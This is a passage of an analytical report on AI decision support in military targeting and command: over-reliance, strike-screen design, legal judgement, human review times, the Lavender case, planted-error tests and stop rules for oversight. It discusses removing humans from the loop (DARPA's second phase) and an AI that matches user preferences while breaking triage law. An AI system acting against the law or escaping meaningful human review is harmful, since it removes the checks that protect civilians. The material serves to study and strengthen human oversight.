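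The same formula shows that an explanation can raise both accuracy and over-reliance. Suppose that without reasons, officers reject 20 percent of good advice and 60 percent of bad advice, so they are right 78 percent of the time. With fluent reasons, they reject only 5 percent of good advice and 30 percent of bad advice, and their accuracy rises to 88.5 percent. If a trial reported only accuracy, the explanations would look like a success, although officers now accept 70 percent of bad advice instead of 40 percent.

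Accuracy is the wrong measure if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose the software says 100 times that a road is safe and is wrong ten times. Sending trucks down a mined road does 20 units of harm, and an unnecessary detour does one. An officer who accepts every recommendation causes 200 units of harm. The officer in the third row of the table catches six errors but rejects nine good recommendations, causing 80 units of harm through the four missed errors and nine through detours, or 89 in total. This officer's checking lowers accuracy to 87 percent but cuts the harm by more than half.

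However, always taking the long road would cause 90 units of harm, which is almost the same. Because the harms are so unequal, advice that is right 90 percent of the time is too unreliable to act on, and the officer should get the road scanned.

Review is less likely to reduce harm when rejecting good advice is the worse mistake. Suppose a system warns of an incoming missile, and ignoring a true warning does five times as much harm as reacting to a false one. If 90 percent of its warnings are true, review reduces harm only if c is more than 45 times r, which a crew with seconds to decide is unlikely to achieve. This result depends heavily on the estimates of relative harm and of the share of warnings that are true. In the Tornado case, a false warning led to two deaths, and true warnings were rarer than the battery's rules assumed.

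Real choices are usually more complicated than this. If officers who reject a bad plan pick another bad one half the time, the required ratio doubles from nine to 18. If several good plans are available, rejecting one does little harm. Checking also takes time, which may matter more than a few more points of accuracy. A headquarters can estimate c and r by planting known errors among good recommendations in an exercise.

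### Comparing the remedies

Some direct evidence supports asking people to judge before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. Overall, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply explaining the advice. Participants disliked them, though, and gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so staff in a busy headquarters would probably look for ways to switch them off.

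Making a judgement before seeing the system's advice may also lead people to cling to their own answers. This approach therefore suits decisions where following bad advice is worse than rejecting good advice, and where the officer knows something the system does not. The convoy decision meets both conditions if the officer knows about the patrol's note and the software does not.

Calibrated confidence can help officers spend their review time on the weaker recommendations. A system is calibrated if, for example, its advice is right 90 percent of the time when its stated confidence is 90 percent. Suppose half of a system's recommendations are right 98 percent of the time and the other half 82 percent. The average is 90 percent, but reviewing the first half improves accuracy only if officers are more than 49 times as likely to correct a wrong recommendation as to replace a right one with a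 wrong one. For the second half, the figure is about 4.6.

People do not always use information about how well a system has been tested. In the study by Kahn and colleagues, cadets switched answers 8.5 percent of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 percent when told testing was still under way. Comparable members of the public barely distinguished between the two, switching 11.7 and 11.4 percent of the time. The researchers had assigned right and wrong answers at random, so the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, but the cadets were responding to a label. That is useful if the label is true but dangerous if a manufacturer has exaggerated it. Even a system that was well calibrated in testing can be badly calibrated against an enemy who has changed tactics.

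Forced comparison makes the user weigh the recommendation against an alternative. The screen could show both roads without marking the recommended one, and ask the user what would have to be true for each to be the better choice. This fits the finding that active verification works better than passive reading, and it should reduce anchoring on one plan. There is less evidence for forced comparison than for judging first. The prompts that led people to question an AI's plan were tested on writing tasks, and Mercado's agent always offered a second plan, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of offering one. Comparison also helps only if the alternative is serious, because pairing the recommended plan with an obviously bad one will make the recommended plan look better.

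Experiencing an aid's failures during training may reduce over-reliance. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the aid's rare failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. Training for headquarters staff should use failures that resemble those of the real system, such as a frozen drone feed or a weapon whose sensor does not work through cloud. If failures are far more frequent in training than in real work, officers may learn to reject good advice.

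Of these remedies, asking users to make their own judgement before they see the AI's advice has the best evidence for reducing over-reliance. Confidence scores that match how often the AI is right would do the most to help users choose what to check when time is short, if developers could keep the scores accurate. Training that exposes users to the AI's failures can support both methods. None of these results comes from experienced commanders working through a long operation.

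### Higher automation and poorer recovery

Hawley describes control as a range. At one end, people do nearly everything by hand. Further along, the machine does much of the work but people make most of the decisions. Under supervisory control, the machine runs the task while people set goals, watch and step in when necessary. At the far end, the machine acts and people cannot intervene.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, found that more automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but worsened situational awareness and performance after a failure. These losses were most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. For the convoy, software that finds and dates the scans carries less of this risk than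 software that picks the road.

People who only supervise also have to stay alert for something that almost never happens. After the Patriot shootdowns, an Army general asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A better display will not fully solve this problem, because the boredom comes from the job. Hawley criticised the Patriot's automatic mode for being almost all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement. A partial remedy would be for the system to gather data and calculate options automatically but require a person to confirm the most important facts, such as an aircraft's identity. This would slow the system down a little, but someone would already be familiar with the situation if anything went wrong.

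### Whether command skill decays

Over time, officers who rely on software may lose the skill they need to check it. Lushenko outlines two views of AI's effect on people's skills and role. Critics warn that AI will deskill people and take over their role in decisions. Others argue that it will increase the need for human judgement, because once machines handle prediction, people still have to decide what matters and what risks to take. Both could be right, since judgement could become more important while officers get less practice at the work that develops it.

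Some of the best direct evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Before the clinics adopted AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients. After adoption, the figure for examinations done without AI was 22.4 percent. This was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Spotting growths is also a narrower skill than commanding a brigade, and doctors practise it many times a week, while few officers plan a real battle even once a year.

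If a backup computer were available, losing the skill of calculating travel times by hand would matter far less than losing the ability to see that a plan depends on an unscanned road. Younger officers who have always had the software may never develop that ability. Armed forces could monitor these skills by having staffs plan without AI several times a year and tracking separate scores for calculation, spotting false assumptions and choosing between risks.

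## Supporting legal and ethical judgement

Choosing between risks becomes a legal matter when a decision may kill civilians. Suppose the convoy has taken the long road, and an armed drone then finds the truck that stood beside the culvert, now in a village yard 40 metres from a clinic. The intelligence officer suspects the truck carries bombs for the short road. Software can help establish the facts, but the law of armed conflict leaves several judgements to the commander.

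### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab school strike, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Both conditions must hold at the time of the attack, so a truck that carried bombs yesterday may not qualify today. When in doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, such as a school, the commander must presume it is civilian.

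The proportionality rule forbids an attack on a military objective if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the commander anticipates. No treaty specifies how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time, so a reckless strike is unlawful even if it turns out well by luck.

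Before weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, the commander must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose weapons and timing that reduce harm. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A screen that goes straight from the target to a casualty estimate leaves out the step in which the commander looks for ways to reduce the expected casualties.

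| Duty | What software can supply | What the commander must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Protected-site lists with the date of the last check; the truck's recent movements | Whether the evidence makes this truck a military objective now |
| Proportionality | A range of likely deaths and injuries, with the conditions behind it | What the attack would achieve, and whether the harm would be excessive |
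| Precautions | Recent evidence of civilians nearby; the effects of a smaller weapon or a later strike | Whether more checking is feasible, and whether a safer option gives up too much |

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people affected by war, accepts that software can help in these ways. Its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* mentions computerised casualty estimates and tools that track civilians or recognise protective emblems.

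All of these tools can miss things. A list may omit a clinic that opened last month, and a drone cannot see people through a roof. The display should therefore read "no clinic listed, list checked in March" instead of "no clinic", and "nobody seen outdoors" instead of "no civilians".

Harm can also spread beyond the blast. *Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon, 2026) describes civilian infrastructure in cities as complex and deeply interconnected. Even in a village, a missile that cuts a power line might stop the water pump, and a model that counts only people near the blast would leave out this harm.

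Designers can make legal duties part of a system's requirements from the start. In *Human-Centred AI in Military Cyber Operations*, Maathuis outlines how to do this for proportionality in cyberattacks. The design team states the military aim, assesses the unintended effects of the malware, identifies the data it needs and decides in advance how much control people will keep. The framework is conceptual, so it does not show whether officers using such a system would judge proportionality better.

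### How a strike screen can steer the commander

A first design for the screen might show "HOSTILE BOMB VEHICLE, 87%" in red at the top, above a clock counting down from four minutes. "Risk: 23/100, LOW" and "Collateral estimate: 2" appear below the clock, and the clinic is listed as "Structure 14" on a second tab. The screen has buttons to approve or reject the strike, but none to wait. "Approve strike" is already selected, so pressing Enter accepts it, while "Reject" opens a box for entering a reason.

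The default makes a strike the easiest choice. The officer can approve it with one key but must explain a refusal in writing, and an officer who only wants ten more minutes has to reject a strike that may later be justified. The order of information also favours a strike. By the time the officer opens the second tab, they already believe the truck is a bomb vehicle and see the clinic as a complication.

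The word "hostile" also presents as fact a judgement the officer has to make. The 87 percent might only be the software's confidence that this is the truck from the culvert, which would not indicate what the truck is carrying.

Wood and colleagues base their warning about framing on a 1981 study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between a certain result and a gamble. The certain result was chosen by 72 percent of participants when it was described as 200 people being saved, but by only 22 percent when it was described as 400 people dying, although the two results are identical. Officers could similarly make different decisions depending on whether they read "Collateral estimate: 2" or "two patients killed".

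The casualty estimate is an average, so the same number can describe very different situations. An estimate of two deaths might mean that two people will almost certainly die. It might also mean that there is a 90 percent chance that the clinic is closed and nobody dies, and a 10 percent chance that it is open and 20 people die. A commander would want to know which situation applies, especially if a phone call could establish whether the clinic is open.

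The risk score is worse because it merges separate legal tests. If the software averages its ratings, a rating of 40 for doubt about the target and 6 for civilian harm gives a score of 23, and so does 6 for doubt and 40 for harm. But the law does not allow a low casualty estimate to make up for weak evidence that the truck is a military objective.

The two ratings can move in opposite directions. If the truck does carry bombs, a missile may set them off 40 metres from the clinic. Stronger evidence of bombs therefore makes the truck more clearly a lawful target but also increases the expected harm. If the casualty model leaves out secondary explosions, as some do, the risk score will fall even though the danger to patients has risen.

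### A screen that shows doubt and the option to wait

| First design | Redesign |
|---|---|
| "Hostile bomb vehicle, 87%" | "Truck. 87% match to the one at the culvert. Cargo not seen." |
| "Structure 14", on a second tab | "Clinic, 40 m. Not known if open today.", next to the truck |
| "Collateral estimate: 2" | "Clinic closed: 0 deaths expected. Clinic open: 10 to 30. Excludes explosion of cargo." |
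| "Risk: 23/100, low" | No combined score |
| Four-minute countdown | "Drone can watch for 70 more minutes. Truck may leave at any time." |
| "Approve strike" already selected | "Keep watching", "Strike" and "Do not strike", with none selected |

The screen should describe waiting as fully as it describes striking. By watching longer, the commander might see men unloading crates or patients entering the clinic. If the only way out of the village runs through open fields, waiting may also give the commander a chance to strike where nobody else would be hurt. The drone may lose the truck, but that would matter fairly little while the convoy is on the long road. If soldiers were already walking towards the culvert, waiting could get them killed, so "Keep watching" should not be the default either.

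The redesign follows several of the ICRC's recommendations. The ICRC wants interfaces that let users challenge an output, show how old the underlying data are and do not overwhelm people with information. It also recommends "tactical patience", which can mean slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought.

However, the Israeli experiments with a replica targeting system showed that more detail does not necessarily make officers more cautious. A trial of the two screens should therefore include strikes that independent lawyers consider justified, unlawful or premature, and compare how often officers approve each kind.

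### DARPA's In the Moment programme

People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about what to do. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up its In the Moment programme to study such decisions. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the aim as building algorithms that share the decision-making attributes of trusted people, for use in battlefield triage (deciding which casualties to treat first). DARPA (2022) planned three and a half years of work in two phases and devoted one of four technical areas to legal, ethical and policy questions.

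*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents triage scenarios built around attributes that earlier research and interviews with triage experts identified as important. Each scenario tests one attribute, such as risk aversion. *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example involving an injured thief and an injured person who had tried to stop the thief. With its ordinary settings, a language model chose to treat the thief first because the thief's injuries were worse. When prompted to give weight to moral desert, it chose to treat the other person first.

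In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) measure decision attributes, including how much priority a medic gives to saving the most lives. They present the medic with a series of dilemmas, such as whether to treat several moderately injured patients or the one with the worst injuries. They score the answers and convert them into a curve that shows how strongly and how consistently the medic leans each way. They do the same for an AI and compare the two curves using Jensen-Shannon divergence, a statistic that is 0 if the curves are identical and rises the more they differ.

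In a simplified version with two choices, suppose a medic favours saving more lives in 80 percent of dilemmas. On a scale from 0 to 1, the divergence is about 0.03 for an AI that does so in 60 percent and 0.28 for one that does so in 20 percent. But a low divergence does not guarantee that the medic and the AI agree about any particular patient. If each favours saving more lives in half of the dilemmas, the divergence is 0 even if they choose differently every time.

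Cohn and colleagues then tested whether people trust an AI more if it resembles them. They first found no significant link among 32 participants, who included military medics, emergency doctors and nurses. In another study, with simpler scenarios and added injury-severity scores, a closer match predicted trust for one attribute, saving the most lives, but not for the other, patients' later quality of life. When the researchers rescored the answers with a new method, the link appeared for both. Because they developed that method after seeing the weaker result, it needs testing on new participants.

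*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports on 64 military medical staff and four other attributes, including how strongly a medic favours members of their own unit. Participants again trusted an AI more if it matched them, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so the match accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between an aligned AI and an ordinary one, they chose the aligned AI 85 percent of the time. Because both options were AIs, this result does not show that medics would hand the decision to either one if they could make it themselves.

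Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, tested 263 civilians with no medical training. When the AI made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. The researchers write that explanations helped most when the AI and the participant agreed, but none of the effects of explanations they report is statistically significant.

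British military medics tried the programme's tools in October 2025 and learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was AI. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an announcement by the UK defence ministry's laboratory, Dstl, gives no results.

These experiments measure trust and willingness to delegate, which people can have even when an AI's decisions are wrong. Under the Geneva Conventions, only urgent medical reasons can determine the order in which medics treat the wounded. An AI that puts a less badly injured comrade ahead of an enemy might match its user's preferences perfectly and still break the law. Preferences about merit or affiliation can legitimately matter, if at all, only when patients' medical needs are equal.

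The same problem would arise with the truck by the clinic, because a commander who readily accepts civilian deaths would probably trust a system that did too. Showing this commander how people with other priorities would decide might be more useful. McVay and colleagues list a related question for future research: whether such systems can help people understand the trade-offs between courses of action.

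The programme is moving away from decision support. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, describes a second phase that began in April 2025 and aims for delegation to AI with no human in the loop. This phase also extends the work to cybersecurity.

### Distance from responsibility

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in 2004 that a weapon's interface can act as a "moral buffer". She wrote that people who act through a computer are further removed from the harm they cause, and may come to feel that the machine is partly or wholly responsible for it. A recommendation from the software adds to this feeling. On the redesigned strike screen, the officer chooses whether to fire a missile near a clinic, instead of pressing Enter to accept the computer's proposal about Structure 14.

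Cummings drew on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s. In one version, 65 percent of participants gave what they thought was the strongest electric shock to a person in another room. In another version, participants had to hold the person's hand on the shock plate, and 30 percent gave the strongest shock. The difference shows the effect of physical closeness, but Milgram did not test screens or automated advice.

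More direct tests use substitutes for lethal decisions. Rutchick and colleagues (2017) had people operate a machine they believed was killing ladybirds, and those who operated it remotely chose to kill more than those in the same room. Berberian and colleagues (2012) found that people in a flight simulator felt less in control of the outcome as automation took over more of the task. Both findings fit Cummings's argument, but neither study involved commanders or compared ways of displaying civilians.

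Physical distance does not always make people feel detached. A 2013 study of US Air Force pilots found that drone pilots received mental-health diagnoses at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjustment for factors such as age and past deployments. Drone crews may watch a person for days before a strike and see the aftermath in detail. How detached users feel may therefore depend more on what the screen shows than on how far away they are.

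Showing people at risk as vividly as possible on a strike screen could draw attention away from those the camera cannot see. For example, a clear image of one child in a clinic's yard could distract an officer from 20 patients indoors. It would be safer to name the building, state who is likely to be inside and give the unseen patients as much prominence as anyone on video. Researchers could test moral distancing directly by changing only the label, from "Structure 14" to "clinic", and comparing officers' decisions and how responsible they felt.

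### What software should leave to people

AI can probably improve compliance with the law. An officer who has reviewed 40 strikes since midnight may not open the protected-site list for the next one, but software will check the list every time. It can also compare more images than a person could and detect that a crowd has gathered since the last review. The ICRC agrees that careful use of AI to support decisions can improve compliance and reduce risks to civilians. But these benefits depend on up-to-date data, which the target database lacked in the Minab case.

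Critics object that software changes the nature of the judgement. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians will weaken if states "treat probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment".

Even without AI, officers can mistake a numerical threshold for a legal or ethical judgement. US forces used to set a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a superior's approval. The number determined who could approve a strike, not whether the deaths would be proportionate. Still, an officer who saw an estimate of eight deaths and a cut-off of ten could easily conclude that the strike was acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018.

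A commander with no casualty estimate may simply assume that nobody will be hurt, so removing numbers would not solve the problem. The critics are right about displays that show a single figure below a threshold, which gives the commander a reason to stop looking. Supporters of AI have a reasonable case for displays that show a range, such as "10 to 30 if the clinic is open", because the commander then has a reason to find out whether the clinic is open.

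The ICRC holds that a person must make legal determinations, including whether an object is a military objective, whether an attack is lawful, and whom to detain and for how long. Software may inform these decisions, but users must never rely on its output alone for a legal assessment. The ICRC would also exclude AI decision support from the command and control of nuclear weapons and bar such systems from feeding recommendations directly into weapons that target people autonomously.

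The campaign group Article 36 wants a stricter limit, under which AI-driven systems could not be the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions. If an officer reads a recommendation, glances at the drone video and approves the strike, the software was not the sole basis for the decision, but it may well have been the primary basis. A headquarters could test for this in exercises by giving some officers the same evidence without the recommendation. If far fewer of them concluded that the truck was a military objective, the recommendation had heavily influenced the officers who saw it.

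## Making human oversight work

An officer may approve a strike after studying the evidence or by only clicking a button, and the approval looks the same afterwards. Five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university discussed such questions at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a congressional hearing held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

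In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (April 2026), the law professor Rebecca Crootof similarly argues that putting a human in the loop is not a solution, because people working with machines make errors of their own, and that the design of the whole targeting process matters more. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills from May and June 2026. Nearly all of them rely on human control, but they do not specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs.

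### What a reviewer needs

Suppose software has matched a truck parked 40 metres from a clinic to one seen near a culvert. An officer's approval of a strike on the parked truck means little unless five conditions hold.

| Condition | For the truck by the clinic | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Ten minutes to watch the video and telephone someone about the clinic | Approvals that come before anyone could have read the evidence |
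| Independent information | A fresh image or a witness that the recommendation did not draw on | Every source on the screen leads back to one report |
| Competence | Knowing that the software matches vehicles and cannot see cargo | The officer misses errors that testers have planted |
| Authority to refuse | "No" stops the strike unless a superior takes over the decision | Strikes go ahead after refusals, with no recorded reason |
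| No penalty | Refusing does not affect the officer's appraisal or next post | Refusals dry up after one reviewer loses the job |

A House bill from July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would help when a model misreads an image, but not when the non-AI source is what gave the AI the wrong information, as the outdated database entry for the Minab school may have done. It would be better to require a source independent enough that it could be free of the AI's errors.

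Competent reviewers know when a particular system is weak. In early tests, according to Just Security, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. Palantir has since improved Maven, but reviewers need the equivalent figures for the current version. They also need targeting expertise. About three months into the Iran war, retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan said on a Council on Foreign Relations panel, *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, that Central Command probably did not have enough targeting experts.

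The last two conditions will be the hardest for outsiders to check, because an officer can have formal power to refuse and still know what the commander wants. Shanahan said that in every US conflict, demand for more targets begins after about two weeks of working through the planned list. He worries that this pressure leads to rubber-stamping. If a headquarters measures its success in targets per day, each refusal lowers its score. Someone outside that headquarters should therefore write the reviewers' appraisals, and a superior who overrules a refusal should have to record the reason and take responsibility by name.

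### The time budget

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, an average of about one every minute and a half. It also cites a book on Project Maven for a later figure of 5,000 in a single day, or about one every 17 seconds.

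Seconds per target = 86,400 × reviewers on duty ÷ targets per day

| Targets per day | 1 reviewer | 10 reviewers | 50 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 (the average over the 38-day campaign) | 4.2 minutes | 42 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 2.9 minutes | 14 minutes |

Keeping ten reviewers on duty around the clock takes 30 people on eight-hour shifts, plus more to cover meal breaks. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that a thousand strikes a day leave about 70 seconds for each decision. The correct figure is about 86 seconds, assuming that decisions come one after another.

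None of these figures measures what happened. The Pentagon's staffing is not public, and reviewers may have checked many of the targets months or years earlier. Shanahan assumed that the Minab compound won quick approval because it was already on a standing list of targets. Even after an early review, somebody has to check on the day of the strike whether anything has changed.

More staff can speed up the analysis of targets, but not their approval by a single commander. Shanahan explained that the officer who decides whether to hit a nominated target is usually a three-star commander, who relies on the staff's work and may discuss each target only briefly. Ten analysts can examine ten buildings at once, but a commander who must approve all 1,000 targets in a day has 86 seconds for each, even working all 24 hours. A headquarters can delegate some approvals or approve fewer targets.

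It can also divide the time unevenly. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 targets need only a five-minute recheck, which takes 75 hours, and the other 100 get an hour each, which takes 100. The combined 175 hours would occupy between seven and eight reviewers for a full 24 hours, fewer than it takes to give every target 14 minutes. The risk is that a target that needs a full review will be put in the five-minute group. If earlier approval were enough to put a target there, the Minab compound would probably have been included. The age of the newest image and the distance to the nearest homes or schools would be safer criteria.

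### Lavender

The best-known account of actual review times comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked individual Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target. According to the report, the main check was whether the target was male, and the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

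An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name gets through 180 an hour, of which about 18 would be wrong. Checking the target's sex can catch an error only when the software has picked a woman, so most of the 18 would remain.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

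These statements do not fully contradict each other. The officers described what they did, while the military described, in part, what its rules required. People under pressure often do less than the rules require. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and which sources they opened would settle much of the dispute, if Israel released them. Human Rights Watch has documented Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza and assessed the risks to civilians. An analyst interviewed by Responsible Statecraft wants policymakers to press Israel on how its human review works in practice.

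The figures from Gaza also change as people repeat them. Feldstein described the 10 percent as an error rate for strikes that used Lavender and Gospel, a related system that nominates buildings. In the original report, it was the share of people in a sample whom Lavender had misidentified. Comparing Lavender's 20 seconds with the 86 seconds for Iran is equally unsafe, because the first is an officer's recollection of a single step and the second comes from dividing a day by a thousand.

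### Testing whether review works

A headquarters can find out much of this itself, starting with its logs. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* proposes continuously archiving a system's actions, the sequence of decisions and operators' inputs for later military and legal review. For the truck, the log should record when the officer opened the case, what the screen showed then, which sources the officer looked at and what happened after the decision. If the officer approved after 15 seconds without opening the clinic's entry, that is strong evidence of rubber-stamping. A case that stayed open for ten minutes is much weaker evidence of careful review, because the officer may have been on the telephone for most of that time.

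Refusal rates are hard to interpret. Suppose one recommendation in 20 is bad and a reviewer catches half of the bad ones. The reviewer would then refuse about five in every 200, and the chance of refusing none would be below 1 percent. A reviewer who approves 200 in a row may therefore be paying little attention, or the software may make fewer bad recommendations than assumed. A target for refusals would be a poor remedy, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting good recommendations, which can do more harm than accepting every recommendation.

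When a reviewer rejects few of the system's recommendations, planted errors can help show whether the system is good or the reviewer is careless. Airport security services already use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener reacts. A headquarters could take an old case, replace the recent image with one from eight years ago and check which reviewers notice. It should do this in exercises or on a separate copy of the system, because an aircraft could be sent to a false target in the live queue.

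These tests need to be fairly large. A reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors could still, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, be missing up to about 14 percent of such errors. If 50 of the day's 1,000 recommendations were bad, seven could get through. Testers should also plant some errors at four in the morning, when a commander is waiting for an answer, because a test on a quiet afternoon can show whether reviewers are able to spot errors but not whether they are free to reject a recommendation under pressure.

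Planted errors can also help establish how much review time is enough, which the Senate bills leave open. Testers could give reviewers 90 seconds for some cases, ten minutes for others and 20 minutes for the rest. If reviewers caught 40, 80 and 83 percent of the errors, ten minutes would be a reasonable minimum for that kind of target, and 90 seconds would clearly be too short.

Shanahan wants the comparison to cover people alone, machines alone and the two together. He thinks people sometimes expect machines to be infallible while excusing human mistakes. He has a point, but the headquarters also needs to know if reviewers catch fewer errors with the software than they did without it, even if the software alone does better than the reviewers alone.

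Stop rules specify in advance when a headquarters will slow down or switch off the system. Ten reviewers who spend 14 minutes on each target can clear about 43 an hour. If the software nominates 60 an hour, about 100 targets will be waiting after six hours, and reviewers will be tempted to work faster. A stop rule would make the targets wait instead, except when friendly troops are already under attack. Other triggers could be a low catch rate for planted errors, a data feed that has stopped updating, or a strike that turns out to have hit the wrong building. Commanders should choose the triggers and say who can restart the system before a campaign begins, because once it is under way there will always be a reason to keep the system running.

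### When slow review costs lives

Commanders have a serious argument for speed. Klare reports that US officers saw Maven's pace as a way to disable Iran's forces before they could recover. A missile launcher that survives because someone was still checking it may kill people an hour later. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which warns about AI in targeting, also accepts that AI handles information at a scale and speed no human team can match. The retired Air Force general David Deptula doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be of much use against a country like China, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*

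Suppose a drone finds what looks like a launcher preparing to fire. If the commander spends ten more minutes checking, there is a 20 percent chance that it will launch a missile that would kill five people, an average of one death. There is also a 5 percent chance that the vehicle is a fuel lorry, in which case a strike would kill ten people. If the check would catch six in ten such mistakes, it would prevent 0.3 deaths on average. On these numbers, the commander should strike without waiting for the check.

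If the target is a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, though, taking the ten minutes does almost no harm and saves the same 0.3 lives. Under the law, what counts as a feasible precaution depends on the time available, although legality is not simply a matter of adding up deaths. The argument for speed is therefore strong for moving launchers but weak for buildings on a standing list, especially on the first day of a war when the attacker has chosen the date.

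Speed can also distract from the purpose of a campaign. Shanahan said of hitting a thousand targets a day that "maybe you only need to hit ten targets," if those are the ones that matter. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents in Afghanistan, which traced half of all civilian harm to misidentification. Special-operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence would improve both, so this does not prove that care caused the success, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that protecting civilians always makes missions less effective.

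### Limits, qualifications and monitoring in service

CSET has five proposals for commanders who use AI decision support.

- **Limits on use.** The commander sets when, where and for what purpose staff may use the system. A brigade might let it rank convoy routes anywhere but nominate targets only outside villages.
- **Qualified operators.** Everyone who uses the system learns its capabilities and limitations. Those involved in lethal operations have to pass an examination suited to their role.
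- **Continuous certification.** Units requalify regularly, and share performance figures with data scientists and testers.
- **A responsible-AI officer in the unit.** This person spreads knowledge about the system and reports incidents to a higher authority, much as safety officers do.
- **Incident records.** The officer documents users' mistakes as well as software faults, so that other units do not repeat them.

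No experiment has yet shown that this package reduces wrong decisions, but it could build on the accident-reporting programmes that armed forces already have. The proposals deal best with competence and least well with pressure. A responsible-AI officer whose career depends on the unit's commander will have the same reasons to keep quiet as any other reviewer.

Certification also has to keep up with changes in the software. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release and created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. A unit that qualified on one model in March may be using another with different weaknesses by May. Rerunning the same set of planted errors with the same reviewers after each change of model would be a fairly easy way to check whether the qualification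 is still valid.

### Which rules reach decision support

Most of the binding rules that people cite in this debate concern weapons, and decision support falls partly or wholly outside them.

| Rule | Does it reach decision support? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Only where the software is part of a weapon system | Update due by 3 September |
| US presidential memorandum NSPM-11 | Yes, as part of national security AI in general | In force since June |
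| US defence bill for 2027 | Yes, in both the House and Senate drafts | Needs a compromise between the chambers |
| NATO principles on AI | Yes, in general terms | Agreed in 2021, revised in 2024 |
| EU AI Act | No, if the system is exclusively military | Exclusion in force |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Not their main subject | No treaty |

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including those that point out possible targets to an operator. It covers software on an armed drone that suggests a truck as a target, but generally not a headquarters map that suggests the same truck. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining the phrase. Shanahan pointed out that it does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, but requires two senior reviews of those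 that select their own targets, one before design and one before fielding.

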